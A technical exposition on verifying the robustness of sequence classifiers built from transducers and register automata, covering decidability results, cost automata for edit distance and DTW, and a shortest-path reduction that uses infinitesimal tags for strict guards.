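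Samanta, Deshmukh and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Robustness Analysis of String Transducers*, require the output change to be at most K times the input change, but only for input changes up to a bound B, since there is little reason to constrain the output when the input is very noisy. This bound makes the problem decidable. For each δ ≤ B, they build a machine that accepts a pair of inputs if they are at distance δ and their outputs are more than Kδ apart. The transducer is robust if none of these machines accepts any pair. The procedure takes polynomial space for a weighted Manhattan distance and exponential space for a weighted edit distance. For *Mealy machines*, which are deterministic transducers that write exactly one letter for each letter they read, it takes logarithmic space for the Manhattan distance and polynomial space for the edit distance.

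Without the bound B, the problem is undecidable even for deterministic transducers. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by reduction from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. That problem is to decide, given word pairs (v₁, w₁), …, (vₖ, wₖ), whether some sequence of indices makes the v's and the w's spell the same string. Their transducer reads a sequence of indices and a mark that selects either the v's or the w's, and writes out the corresponding words. They choose the distances so that two outputs are too far apart exactly when they spell the same string. The transducer is then 1-robust exactly when the correspondence problem has no solution. The output distance in this proof is artificial, since it is 2 between copies of the same letter with different marks but only 1 between different letters. The proof therefore rules out an algorithm that works for every weighted Manhattan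 distance, but not necessarily one for a particular distance used in practice.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time for *synchronized* transducers, such as Mealy machines, whose output is never more than a fixed number of letters ahead of or behind the input. Henzinger and colleagues reduce it to a search for a path below a threshold in a weighted automaton. They also require the distance automata to be *functional*, meaning that all accepting runs on the same pair of words have the same weight. Without this condition the problem is undecidable again. A violation of K-robustness requires two outputs to be far apart, and if the distance is a minimum over many runs, one high-weight run doesn't prove this because another run may have a lower weight. A classifier flip requires two words to be close, which a single low-weight run does prove. The usual automaton for edit distance is not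 functional, because each run is one of many possible alignments.

If K is not fixed in advance, the problem is easier. For weighted Manhattan distances on finite words, Henzinger and colleagues can decide whether a transducer with at most one output per input is K-robust for some K. They look for a loop that increases the distance between outputs faster than the distance between inputs, and if there is none, they compute a K that works. *Edit Distance of Finite-Valued Transducers* (2026) proves that the edit distance between two transducers is computable when each input has a bounded number of outputs. Previously this was known only for transducers with at most one output per input, and for transducers in general the distance is uncomputable.

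## Register automata for numeric sequences and for perturbation costs

A finite automaton has a separate transition for each letter, so it cannot read arbitrary rational numbers. In their glucose study, Filiot and colleagues avoided this limit by treating intervals of readings as letters. This works for a pattern like "below 70 mg/dl for three hours", which compares every reading with a fixed threshold, but not for a classifier that compares readings with one another.

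With bins of width 1, the sequences (1.2, 1.7) and (1.7, 1.2) become the same word, although only the first is strictly increasing. Finer bins don't remove the problem, because finitely many bins have to cover infinitely many numbers. Some bin therefore contains two values a < b, and an automaton that reads only bins gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same label. Finer bins also make the automaton larger. Over the whole numbers from 1 to N, a DFA for "strictly increasing" needs N + 2 states: one for each possible last value, a start state and a rejecting state.

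A *symbolic finite automaton* handles an infinite alphabet without bins by labeling its transitions with predicates such as "positive" or "even" instead of letters. Each predicate applies to a single entry, so the automaton can compare two positions only by encoding the earlier value in its state. *Symbolic Register Automata* (D'Antoni, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) gives a text-processing example, a pattern that checks whether all products in a list have the same three-character code and the same lot number. A symbolic finite automaton needs more than 100 billion states to check this, while an automaton with registers can do this with fewer than 50.

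### Deterministic register automata

A *register automaton* has finitely many states and k registers r₁, …, rₖ, each of which holds one rational number and starts at 0. Write curr for the entry that the automaton is reading. Every transition from a state p to a state q has two labels:

- The *guard* is a list of comparisons that must all hold. Each compares two items by <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >, and an item is a register, a rational constant or curr.
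- The *assignment* gives every register a new value, which is a constant, the old value of some register, or curr.

All registers update simultaneously, which matters when values move between them. *Register automata with linear arithmetic* (Chen, Lengál and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an automaton that tracks the two largest entries so far. When a new maximum arrives, the automaton assigns r₁ := curr and r₂ := r₁. Since r₂ receives the old value of r₁, it now holds the previous maximum. If the two assignments ran in that order instead, both registers would hold the new value.

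A *configuration* consists of a state and the register contents. A *run* starts in the start state with all registers at 0 and takes one transition per entry. The automaton accepts a sequence if some run on it ends in an accepting state. The automaton is *deterministic* (a DRA) if no configuration and entry together satisfy the guards of two different transitions. If a DRA's configuration and the next entry satisfy no guard, the run stops and the DRA rejects the sequence.

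The DRA for "strictly increasing" has one register r and two states, of which only "up" is accepting:

| From | Guard | Assignment | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | r := curr | up |
| up | curr > r | r := curr | up |

On the sequence 1, 4, 6, the register holds 1, then 4, then 6, and the run ends in "up". On 1, 4, 4, the last entry fails the test curr > r, so the automaton rejects. The automaton reads the first entry in a separate start state because r starts at 0. If "up" were also the start state, the automaton would reject −3, 2 at the first entry.

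Robustness verification also needs an automaton for the other label. For a DRA this is as easy as for a DFA: add a non-accepting state for the runs that would otherwise stop, then swap accepting and non-accepting states. Here the new state, "broken", receives a transition from "up" with the guard curr ≤ r, and it loops on every entry. After the swap, "broken" accepts exactly the sequences that are not strictly increasing. (The start state also becomes accepting, but only the empty sequence ends there.)

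Every nondeterministic finite automaton has an equivalent DFA, but D'Antoni and colleagues note that the same is not true of register automata. A nondeterministic register automaton can recognize the language "some value occurs twice" with one register. It stores the value at some entry and accepts if that value occurs again. One successful choice of entry is enough. A deterministic register automaton (DRA) for this language would also yield one for its complement, "all values are different". But recognizing the complement requires storing every value so far, which no fixed number of registers can do. So no DRA can implement a classifier that detects repeated values anywhere in a sequence of any length.

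### Higher highs and higher lows

Hong and colleagues use a DRA with three registers to express a rule from technical stock analysis. A price series is in an uptrend if each peak is higher than the last peak and each trough is higher than the last trough. Register r₁ holds the last trough, r₂ the last peak and r₃ the previous price. The series begins at 0 and falls first. The automaton reads the fall to the first trough in state q₀ and the rise to the first peak in q₁. It then alternates between q₂, where it waits for a higher trough, and q₃, where it waits for a higher peak.

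For 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8 the run looks like this:

| Price | What the price reveals | r₁, last trough | r₂, last peak | r₃, previous price | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | q₀ |
| −1 | | 0 | 0 | −1 | q₀ |
| 5 | −1 was a trough | −1 | 0 | 5 | q₁ |
| 3 | 5 was a peak | −1 | 5 | 3 | q₂ |
| 7 | 3 was a trough | 3 | 5 | 7 | q₃ |
| 9 | | 3 | 5 | 9 | q₃ |
| 6 | 9 was a peak | 3 | 9 | 6 | q₂ |
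| 8 | 6 was a trough | 6 | 9 | 8 | q₃ |

The troughs (−1, 3, 6) and the peaks (5, 9) both increase, so the automaton accepts. It detects a turning point one step late, when the price changes direction, and this delay determines how robust the label is.

Suppose only the last price may change. Before it arrives, the automaton is in q₂ with r₁ = 3 and r₃ = 6. Any price above 6 confirms 6 as a higher trough. The most recent low, 6, isn't a trough until the price rises again. A price above 3 but no higher than 6 therefore leaves the automaton in q₂, where it still accepts, because the price may still be falling to a trough above 3. Only a price of 3 or less breaks the rule. Under last-letter cost, the smallest change that flips the label is from 8 to 3, and the classifier is robust at this sequence for every δ ≤ 5.

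If the series ends in 3.01 instead of 8, the automaton still accepts, but a drop of 0.01 flips the label. Hong and colleagues motivate last-letter cost with charts of S&P 500 closing prices from February and June 2024, which show the same contrast.

### Two heads and an accumulator

The distance between v and w requires an automaton that reads both sequences. A *register automaton with accumulator* (RAA) has one head on v and one on w, and it adds up a cost in an accumulator, acc. Its guards and assignments may refer to both current entries, curr₁ under the head on v and curr₂ under the head on w. Each transition has two more labels:

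- The *head move* is 1, 2 or both. A head that stays put remains on its entry, so the next transition can read that entry again.
- The *increment* has the form acc += a₁·curr₁ + a₂·curr₂ + b with rational constants a₁, a₂ and b. It must not be negative for any values that satisfy the guard.

A run starts with both heads on the first entries. It is accepting if it ends in an accepting state with both heads past the end of their sequences. The RAA may be nondeterministic, and D(v,w) is the smallest total over all accepting runs, or ∞ if there are none.

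Every transition moves at least one head, so a run on sequences of lengths n and m has at most n + m steps. The number of runs is therefore finite, and the minimum exists.

Each increment is *affine*, meaning it is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. The absolute difference |curr₁ − curr₂| isn't affine, but it equals either curr₁ − curr₂ or curr₂ − curr₁, and a guard can select the right one. Once we fix v and a list of transitions, the guards become linear inequalities in the entries of w, and the total cost becomes a linear function of those entries. The search for a minimum-cost flip relies on this linearity. Affine increments exclude squares. The variant of DTW with p = 2, which Liu and colleagues use by default, is not piecewise linear, so no RAA computes it.

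Banning negative increments keeps every edge weight in the later shortest-path problem non-negative, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. It also limits how far w can be from the original sequence. If a run's total cost is below δ, every increment is also below δ, so under Manhattan cost with δ = 1, each entry of w is within 1 of the entry it replaces. If negative increments were allowed, an entry could differ by 1,000 and a later transition could cancel the cost.

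Finally, the accumulator is *write-only*, meaning that no guard may test it. As in a weighted automaton, the algorithm can therefore keep only the run with the smallest accumulator value for each configuration. If a guard could test acc ≥ 4, a run with acc = 3 might be unable to continue from a configuration where a run with acc = 5 could, so the algorithm would have to keep both.

### Transitions for the five costs

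Hamming, Manhattan, edit distance and DTW each need only one state, which is both start state and accepting state, and no registers. (Hong and colleagues give DTW a separate start state, but it makes a difference only for empty sequences.)

| Cost | Heads that move | Guard | Added to acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | both | curr₁ = curr₂ | 0 |
| | both | curr₁ < curr₂ | 1 |
| | both | curr₁ > curr₂ | 1 |
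| Manhattan | both | curr₁ ≤ curr₂ | curr₂ − curr₁ |
| | both | curr₁ > curr₂ | curr₁ − curr₂ |
| Edit | both | curr₁ = curr₂ | 0 |
| | both | curr₁ ≠ curr₂ | 1 |
| | 1 | none | 1 |
| | 2 | none | 1 |
| DTW | 1, 2 or both | curr₁ ≤ curr₂ | curr₂ − curr₁ |
| | 1, 2 or both | curr₁ > curr₂ | curr₁ − curr₂ |

For the Hamming and Manhattan distances, the heads always move together. If the sequences differ in length, one head finishes first and no transition can move the other alone, so the cost is ∞.

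The automaton for last-letter cost has two states. In the first, it moves both heads at no cost as long as the entries are equal. At any point it may instead guess that the current entries are the last ones. It then adds |curr₁ − curr₂|, again by two guarded transitions, and moves to the accepting state, which has no outgoing transitions. If the guess is wrong, the run is stuck with entries left to read and does not count.

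The edit automaton guesses in the same sense. Its four transitions keep an entry, replace one, delete one from v and insert one into w. (The version by Hong and colleagues has a fifth, which deletes and inserts at once for 2. It never lowers the minimum, since replacing the entry costs 1.) Recall the pair v = 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 and w = 1, 3, 7, 10 from the definition of edit distance. The cheapest run is:

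| curr₁ | curr₂ | Heads that move | Added | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | both | 0 | keep 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | delete 2 |
| 3 | 3 | both | 0 | keep 3 |
| 7 | 7 | both | 0 | keep 7 |
| 9 | 10 | both | 1 | replace 9 with 10 |

In the second row, the automaton could also have replaced the 2 with the 3. The entries it has read so far don't determine which choice is better. If it replaces the 2 and keeps moving both heads, it has to replace the next two entries and then delete the 9, for a total of 4. For this pair, 681 different sequences of the three moves bring both heads to the end, and the minimum over all runs gives the best alignment.

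DTW works the same way, except that a head stays in place to match its entry again. For v = 1, 4, 6 and w = 1, 1, 4, 6, the head on v stays on the 1 while the head on w moves from the first 1 to the second. Then both heads advance together, and the total is 0. The head on w can advance any number of times while the head on v stays in place, so the automaton does not limit the length of a witness.

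Since one cheap run is enough to prove a flip, only the classifier's automaton has to be deterministic.

### When one head finishes first

To compute the edit distance between 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, the automaton first takes two zero-cost steps, which leave the second head finished and the first on the 3. It should then delete the 3 at a cost of 1, but curr₂ no longer exists. Hong and colleagues therefore let a transition fire with a finished head, provided it neither reads nor moves that head. Deletion has no guard and a constant increment, so it can still fire. Insertion likewise works after the first head has finished.

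If every transition needed an entry under both heads, the last step of any accepting run would have to move both heads off their final entries. The automaton would then have to match the 3 with the 2 and delete an earlier entry, and the distance would be 2. The 2025 version of the paper doesn't define what a guard means when a head has passed its last entry, and the revision adds a rule for this case.

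The DTW automaton reads both entries in every transition, so it stops as soon as either head finishes. This is correct for DTW because a warping path ends at the pair of last entries, and the only way to finish both sequences from there is to move both heads at once.

### Costs made to measure

Users can also write their own RAA. The increment 2·curr₁ − 2·curr₂ for curr₁ > curr₂ makes a fall in price count twice as much as a rise. A second state lets the automaton weight the first missing reading of a sensor dropout more heavily than later ones, much like the burst errors in Filiot and colleagues' transducers.

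The five standard costs use no registers, but a cost that depends on earlier values does use them. In their 2025 version, Hong and colleagues describe distances that are ∞ unless w belongs to a chosen register-automaton language. An analyst could use such a distance to exclude implausible perturbations, for instance by allowing only price series that never fall below their first price. The RAA then stores the first entry of w in a register and compares every later entry with it.

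### What the guards cannot test

A guard compares values but does no arithmetic with them, so a DRA cannot recognise "every price exceeds the previous one by at least 1". Let c be the largest constant in some DRA, counting the initial 0. Stretching the number line above c by a factor of 2 moves c + x to c + 2x for every positive x. This leaves the result of every comparison unchanged, so the DRA gives the stretched sequence the same label. But the sequence c + 1, c + 1.6 violates the rule, while its stretched version, c + 2, c + 3.2, satisfies it. The same limitation applies to rules about percentage changes, sums and moving averages.

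The limitation also applies to cost automata. For example, a Hamming cost that counts only the entries that differ by more than some threshold c is not routine to construct when c > 0, because the test curr₁ − curr₂ > c involves a subtraction. The 2025 version describes this construction as routine, and the revision leaves the cost out. One can still write a separate automaton for each input v, because vᵢ is then a known number and curr₂ > vᵢ + c compares an entry with a constant.

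Hong and colleagues name guards with linear arithmetic as future work, with financial indicators in mind. With such guards, no algorithm can decide in general whether an automaton accepts any sequence at all, because two registers can form a *two-counter machine*, which can carry out any computation. The guard curr = r + 1 with the assignment r := curr adds 1 to a register, curr = r − 1 with the same assignment subtracts 1, and r = 0 tests for zero. Chen and colleagues give this undecidability as the reason researchers have mostly kept arithmetic out of register automata.

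Robustness at a single input v can be easier to decide than the general question. Under Hamming, Manhattan and last-letter cost, the perturbed sequence w has as many entries as v, and under edit distance the radius limits the number of insertions. There are therefore finitely many lists of transitions to check, and each gives a system of linear inequalities. The problem thus stays decidable even with linear guards, though checking may be slow. This argument fails under DTW because w can have any length.

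Chen and colleagues allow arithmetic but separate it from the tests. Their automata have *control variables*, which guards can compare, and *data variables*, which can hold weighted sums of other variables but which no guard may test. At the end, the automaton outputs a number, for example the sum of all entries or the number of times the maximum occurs. Guards cannot test the accumulator of an RAA either. If guards could compare two data variables, or even read the last binary digit of one, Chen and colleagues' model would be as powerful as a general computer. With the separation, an algorithm can decide whether the automaton ever outputs a number other than 0. No algorithm can decide whether it ever outputs exactly 0, even for deterministic automata.

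*Symbolic register automata*, introduced by D'Antoni and colleagues, extend the guards differently. A transition can test the current entry with any predicate from a decidable theory and check whether that entry equals a register's content. These automata can recognise the lists of even integers whose first and last entries coincide, which a DRA cannot do because no finite set of constants picks out the even numbers. However, they cannot test the order of entries at different positions, so they cannot recognise the strictly increasing sequences. The argument about bins applies again, because there are two values a < b that satisfy the same predicates.

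Predicates also complicate the search for an accepted sequence. In one example by D'Antoni and colleagues, the first transition stores a non-zero multiple of 3, and the second requires that same number to be a multiple of 5 between 0 and 10. Some numbers pass each test, but none passes both. Their algorithm therefore records which predicates each stored value has satisfied.

| Deterministic model | What guards can test | Does it accept anything? | Do two automata agree everywhere? |
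|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | order and equality with registers and constants | decidable | decidable |
| Symbolic register automaton | predicates on one entry, equality with registers | decidable | decidable |
| Control and data variables | order between control variables | decidable | decidable |
| Registers with linear arithmetic in guards | sums and differences | undecidable | undecidable |

For nondeterministic automata, the problem in the last column is undecidable in every row. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a known reduction from Post's correspondence problem that already applies to plain register automata.

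## The reduction from register-automaton robustness to a shortest path

Over a finite alphabet, a shortest path in a finite graph gives the distance to the nearest flip. For a register automaton, the corresponding graph would be infinite because a register can hold any rational number. Hong and colleagues prove that the entries of w can be restricted to a finite set C without changing the distance, provided the search also tracks infinitesimally small deviations from the numbers in C. The classifier, the cost automaton, v and δ determine C.

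The main theorem concerns a DRA with any fixed number of registers and a cost that some RAA computes. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the DRA is robust at v up to δ, and it returns a witness if the DRA is not. The proof first reduces robustness to *coverability*, the question of whether an RAA has an accepting run of cost less than δ on v and some second sequence. It then reduces coverability to a shortest-path problem.

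### One automaton for the cost and the label

Suppose the classifier accepts v. A flip is then a sequence w that the complement DRA accepts. (If the classifier rejects v, the classifier itself replaces its complement.) The first step is to build a single RAA that adds up the cost of turning v into w and accepts only if w has the other label.

A state of this *product* is a pair of a state of the cost automaton and a state of the complement DRA. When a transition of the cost automaton moves the head on w, the DRA also reads the entry that the head is about to leave, and both guards must hold. When only the head on v moves, the DRA stays in its state. The DRA therefore reads each entry of w exactly once. Since the DRA has only one run on w, the product has no choices beyond those of the cost automaton. The product has an accepting run only if w is a flip, and the minimum cost of such a run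 is then D(v,w). So the classifier is not robust at v up to δ exactly when the product has an accepting run on v that costs less than δ.

The DRA must step only when the head on w moves. Take the classifier "has at least three entries" at v = 1, 4, 6. Under DTW, the sequence 1, 4 is a nearest flip, at distance 2, because the head on w can stay on the 4 while the head on v moves from 4 to 6. A DRA that stepped on every transition would read 1, 4, 4 and count three entries. Every run on v has at least three transitions, so this product would never accept, and a verifier based on it would certify the classifier at every radius. The 2025 version defines the product this way, which is correct for Hamming and Manhattan cost, where both heads always move together, but unsound for edit distance and DTW.

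For "strictly increasing" under Manhattan cost, the product has three states, "start", "up" and "broken", and one register r. Each of the complement DRA's four transitions combines with the two Manhattan transitions, so the product has eight transitions. One of them goes from "up" to "broken" when curr₂ ≤ r and curr₁ > curr₂, and adds curr₁ − curr₂ to the cost. The only accepting state that matters is "broken".

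### A bound on the entries

The next step limits the entries of w to a range from −α to α. This ensures that there is a choice of values with the smallest distance, or at least a limit of choices with ever smaller distances.

In a run that costs less than δ, a transition may add a·d + b to the cost, where d is an entry of w and a ≠ 0. The entry of v under the other head is a known number, so b includes it. No increment is negative and the total is less than δ, so 0 ≤ a·d + b < δ, and d lies between −b/a and (δ − b)/a. Under Manhattan cost, these bounds are vᵢ and either vᵢ + δ or vᵢ − δ.

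Constant increments do not limit d in this way. Under Hamming cost, 1, 4, 1000 is as close to 1, 4, 6 as 1, 4, 7 is. But the size of such an entry is also irrelevant to the classifier, which only compares it with other numbers. Let M be the largest absolute value among the constants in the two automata, the entries of v and the limits from the last paragraph. The map

x ↦ M + (x − M)/(1 + x − M) for x > M,

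together with its mirror image for x < −M, leaves the numbers from −M to M alone and squeezes all others into the two gaps just outside. It sends rational numbers to rational numbers and keeps their order, so the run on the squeezed sequence passes the same guards and costs the same. With M = 6, it turns the 1000 into a number just below 7. Hence α = M + 1 is large enough, and the product can require −α ≤ curr₂ ≤ α whenever the DRA reads an entry.

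In the running example, v = 1, 4, 6 and δ = 3 under Manhattan cost. The largest limit is 6 + 3 = 9, so α = 10.

### Why finitely many values are enough

Now fix a list t of transitions that leads to an accepting state, and ask which sequences w can follow it. Registers only hold constants and copies of earlier entries. Each guard therefore becomes an inequality between two entries of w, or between an entry and a constant. The sequences that satisfy all of them form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, and the cost is a linear function on this region:

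f(w) = Σᵢ (aᵢ · d(i) + bᵢ)

where d(i) is the entry of w that the i-th transition reads. A guard with ≠ would cut the region in two, so the proof treats "smaller" and "larger" as separate cases.

One such list in the example raises or keeps the 1, raises or keeps the 4, lowers the 6, and finds the order broken at the third entry. Setting w₁ = 1 adds nothing to the cost and leaves a region in the plane:

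4 ≤ w₂ ≤ 10, −10 ≤ w₃ < 6, w₃ ≤ w₂, with cost (w₂ − 4) + (6 − w₃).

With its boundary included, the region has five corners.

| w₂ | w₃ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | −10 | 16 |
| 10 | −10 | 22 |

A linear function on a bounded polytope takes its minimum at a corner, and here that minimum is 2. The flip 1, 5, 5 also gives 2, but it lies on the edge between two corners, so the search can skip it.

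All the corner coordinates belong to the set

C = {−10, 0, 1, 4, 6, 10}.

In general, C consists of 0 (the initial register value), the constants in the guards and assignments, the entries of v, and ±α. C always suffices because the entries of any w in the region can be moved to values in C without increasing the distance from v. For example, 1, 5.5, 5 is at distance 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Lowering the 5.5 to 5 reduces the distance to 2, and the constraint w₃ ≤ w₂ prevents lowering that entry further on its own. Both 5s can then be lowered together until they reach the bound w₂ ≥ 4, which gives 1, 4, 4. The distance stays at 2 during this move because the second entry gets closer to its value in v by as much as the third gets farther from its own.

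The same procedure works for every list of transitions. Two entries of w belong to the same group if some constraint between them currently holds with equality. If no constraint ties a group to a number in C, the whole group can move slightly up or down without violating a constraint. Because the cost is linear, it does not increase in at least one of these directions. We move the group in that direction until it meets another group or a number in C, which happens at ±α at the latest. Each move merges two groups or fixes one at a number in C, so the procedure ends with all entries in C.

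Hong and colleagues make the same argument using vertices, the technical term for corners. A vertex is a point of the region that is not the midpoint of two other points in it. If one of the vertex's groups were free to move, shifting that group by +ε and by −ε would give two points of the region with the vertex halfway between them.

There are too many lists for a verifier to solve a small optimisation problem for each one. For a v with n entries, (n − 1)·2ⁿ lists lead to "broken" under Manhattan cost. That is 16 lists for the example and about 20 million for a sequence of length 20. Under DTW, there are infinitely many.

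### The graph

A graph search avoids listing them, because lists that reach the same situation can share the rest of the calculation. A vertex of the graph records

- the state of the product,
- the position of the head on v, from 1 to n + 1,
- a value from C for each register,
- the *pending letter*, which is the value of the current entry of w if the run has already read it, and a blank otherwise, and
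- a tag for infinitesimal deviations, which matters only for strict guards.

The graph has an edge for each transition and each value from C that the next entry of w can take, provided the guard holds. The edge's weight is the transition's increment. The search starts at the vertex with the start state, the head on the first entry of v, all registers at 0 and no pending letter. Its targets are the vertices with an accepting state, the head past the end of v and no pending letter.

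The pending letter is necessary because an RAA can read the same entry of w several times. In the "has at least three entries" example under DTW, the run uses two transitions to compare the second entry of w with both the 4 and the 6. If the transitions could use different values for that entry, the first would use 4 and the second 6, and the path would have weight 0 even though no single number equals both. The graph of the 2025 version has this defect. In the revised graph, the first transition uses 4 and stores it as the pending letter, and the second must also use 4, which adds 2. The pending letter becomes blank again only when the head on w advances. A transition that does not read w, such as a deletion under edit distance, leaves it unchanged.

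For a fixed number of registers, the size of this graph is polynomial in the sizes of the two automata and v, but each additional register multiplies it by the size of C.

### "Strictly increasing" at 1, 4, 6

Under Manhattan cost both heads always move together, so the pending letter is blank between transitions. In "broken" the register no longer affects anything, so vertices that differ only in r can be merged. The implementation by Hong and colleagues also drops register values that no later guard can depend on, and builds only as much of the graph as the search needs.

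For the moment, treat curr > r as satisfied when the two are equal. These are then the shortest distances from the start:

| | after the 1st entry | after the 2nd | after the 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, r = −10 | 11 | 25 | 41 |
| up, r = 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| up, r = 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| up, r = 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| up, r = 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| up, r = 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| broken | ∞ | 3 | 2 |

In the first column, each number is the distance from r to 1. In the second, the 0 for r = 4 comes from keeping both the 1 and the 4. The 3 for "broken" comes from lowering the 4 to 1 or raising the 1 to 4.

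In the last column, "broken" has distance 2, and two paths have this weight. The path that spells 1, 4, 4 reaches r = 4 with weight 0 and then reads another 4 in place of the 6, which adds weight 2. The path that spells 1, 6, 6 raises the 4 to 6, which adds weight 2, and then keeps the 6.

Treating > as ≥ can only add edges, so it cannot make the shortest path longer. The path for 1, 4, 4 satisfies all the original guards, so it is also a shortest path without the added edges. The distance is therefore exactly 2, which agrees with the hand calculation. Since 2 < 3, the classifier is not robust up to δ = 3, and 1, 4, 4 is a witness. Dijkstra's algorithm visits vertices in order of distance and can stop as soon as it reaches a target or the distance reaches δ, so it never has to explore the larger numbers in the table.

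Some of the distances in the table come from sequences that satisfy only the relaxed guards. The 3 for r = 1 after the second entry comes from 1, 1, which is not strictly increasing and should have led to "broken". Strictly increasing sequences such as 1, 1.001 can get arbitrarily close to 1, 1, so relaxing the guard does not affect the result here.

### Strict guards

In other cases, relaxing the guards gives the wrong verdict. The simplest example is the guard r < curr < r, which no number satisfies, although its relaxed form r ≤ curr ≤ r holds when curr = r.

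This guard can arise when two registers hold the same value, even though no one would write it directly. For example, a classifier might reject a sequence if some entry lies strictly between the smallest and largest earlier entries. A DRA keeps these two values in r₁ and r₂ and moves to "broken" when r₁ < curr < r₂. If v = 5, 5, 5 and only the last entry may change, as under last-letter cost, both registers hold 5 when the DRA reads that entry. No number lies strictly between 5 and 5, so the classifier is robust at v for every δ. After relaxation, the guard becomes r₁ ≤ curr ≤ r₂, which the unchanged last entry satisfies, so the search reports a flip at distance 0. Such a verifier still never certifies a non-robust input, but it raises false alarms for which no witness exists.

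The proof in the 2025 version relaxes all strict guards in this way. It relies on a lemma that the closure of a region (the region plus its boundary) equals the region that the relaxed guards define. The lemma holds whenever at least one sequence satisfies the strict guards. If none does, as for 5, 5, 5, the region and its closure are empty, but the relaxed guards still allow a point. The lemma's proof uses induction on the number of transitions. Each step approximates a boundary value by values that satisfy the strict guard, which fails when no such values exist.

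Forbidding edges that violate a strict guard doesn't work either. Under Manhattan cost, the first two entries of 5, 5, 5 may change too, and 5, 5.02, 5.01 is a flip at distance 0.03. Smaller changes give flips at any positive distance, so the classifier isn't robust for any δ. Flips with all their entries in C can't get arbitrarily close to 5, 5, 5, because they need three different values from C. The graph has to distinguish the two situations even though every value in both is 5.

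The revision does this with *tangent tags*. It treats each stored value as x + εd, where x is its base value in C, d is an offset and ε is a small positive number. Constants have offset 0. A tag records the order of the offsets, but not their values, among the registers and pending letter that share a base value. A guard holds under a tag if it holds for all sufficiently small ε > 0.

Under Manhattan cost, the three entries can be 5, 5 + 2ε and 5 + ε. Then r₁, r₂ and the last entry have offsets 0, 2 and 1, so the guard r₁ < curr < r₂ holds. The edge weights use only the base values, so the path has weight 0. Under last-letter cost, the first two entries must equal those of v, so both registers have offset 0. No offset lies strictly between 0 and 0, so the edge to "broken" doesn't exist.

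The number of tags depends only on the number of registers. A single register has at most three tags for each base value, since its offset is negative, zero or positive. If a pending letter has the same base value as the register, there are 13 ways to order the two offsets and zero, with ties allowed.

With tags, each direction of the correctness proof takes a few lines.

*From a flip to a path.* Let w be a flip with cost less than δ. Sliding its entries as above gives a sequence w′ over C that has no higher cost and satisfies at least the relaxed guards. Each guard is a linear inequality that holds at w, and its relaxed form holds at w′, so the guard holds at every point w′ + ε(w − w′) with 0 < ε < 1. The differences w − w′ are thus offsets that satisfy all the guards, and their order gives the tags of a path with the same cost as w′.

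*From a path to a flip.* Given a path of weight less than δ, we choose a number for each offset in turn, in the order that the tags prescribe. The rational numbers are dense, so another offset always fits between two different ones. The path contains finitely many comparisons, and each holds once ε is small enough, so a single ε works for all of them. As ε shrinks, the cost of the resulting sequence approaches the weight of the path, so some ε gives a flip with cost less than δ.

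### Infinitesimals in other solvers

Computing with a symbolic small number comes from solvers that decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, Dutertre and de Moura replace a strict bound x > l with x ≥ l + ε. They represent each number c + kε as a pair (c, k) and compare pairs by c first, then by k if the c values are equal. At the end they substitute a small enough rational number for ε. In *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Linear Programming for Strict Inequalities*, Nalbach, Ábrahám and Kremer (2021) report that solvers such as Z3 and Yices use this method, which was proposed in 2006 but not formally proved correct until 2014. They give a more general proof, showing that if a system with strict inequalities has a solution, it has one infinitesimally close to a vertex of the closure, even when the vertex itself violates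 some of the inequalities.

A robustness graph cannot use the pairs directly as vertices, because k can be any rational number and there would be infinitely many of them. Recording only the order of the values is enough, because the guards of a DRA compare values without adding or scaling them.

Researchers who verify real-time systems use a similar graph. A *weighted timed automaton* has clocks that run continuously and a weight that can grow as time passes. The *corner-point abstraction* replaces the continuous clock values with the corners of finitely many regions. Under suitable conditions, the minimum-weight path in the resulting finite graph has the same weight as the minimum-weight run of the automaton. *Symbolic Optimal Reachability in Weighted Timed Automata* (2016) builds on this result. Strict constraints cause the same difficulty in timed automata. The proof in *ω-Regular Energy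 Problems* (2022) moves every delay to an endpoint of its region, even if the constraint excludes that endpoint. To compensate, the paper tests whether the automaton can run on an initial energy of c + ε instead of c.

### When no flip is the nearest

For the classifier "never decreasing", the DRA stays in "up" if curr ≥ r and moves to "broken" if curr < r. The set C and the base values along a shortest path are the same as before. The run keeps the 1 and the 4, then reads a third entry with base value 4. This entry needs a negative offset to satisfy curr < r, so it stands for 4 − ε. The path has weight 2.

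A real flip along this path has the form 1, 4, 4 − ε and is at distance 2 + ε. For δ = 3, any ε between 0 and 1 gives a witness, for instance 1, 4, 3.9 at distance 2.1. No flip is at distance exactly 2, and for every flip there is a closer one. The weight of the shortest path is therefore the infimum of the distances, which is not always a minimum. Hong and colleagues show the same effect with a single entry 5 that has to drop below 3, where the infimum is again 2. In their 2025 version, they promised a closest flip in every case. In the revision, they promise a witness whose distance exceeds the infimum by less than any ε the user chooses.

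This does not affect the verdict, because the neighbourhood contains only sequences at distance less than δ. If it included sequences at distance exactly δ, the verifier would also have to check whether some flip attains the infimum.

The tags help to answer that question. If the base values along a shortest path already satisfy all strict guards, they form a nearest flip. But the search may find a different shortest path first. For "strictly increasing", it could find one that lowers both the 4 and the 6 to 4 − ε, which also has weight 2. With ε = 0.01, this gives the witness 1, 3.99, 3.99 at distance 2.02, although 1, 4, 4 is nearer.

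The infimum can be attained even when the shortest path needs offsets. Suppose a classifier rejects 1, x, x for every x strictly between 4 and 6, and accepts everything else. The shortest path has the base values 1, 4, 4 with positive offsets, because x cannot equal 4. But 1, 4.01, 4.01 has cost 0.01 + 1.99 = 2, so this flip attains the infimum. Raising x increases the cost at one entry by as much as it reduces the cost at the other.

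### Where the proof needs non-negative costs

The sliding argument works for any linear cost on a bounded region, even if some increments are negative. The bound requires nonnegative increments, because otherwise a later transition could cancel a large increment.

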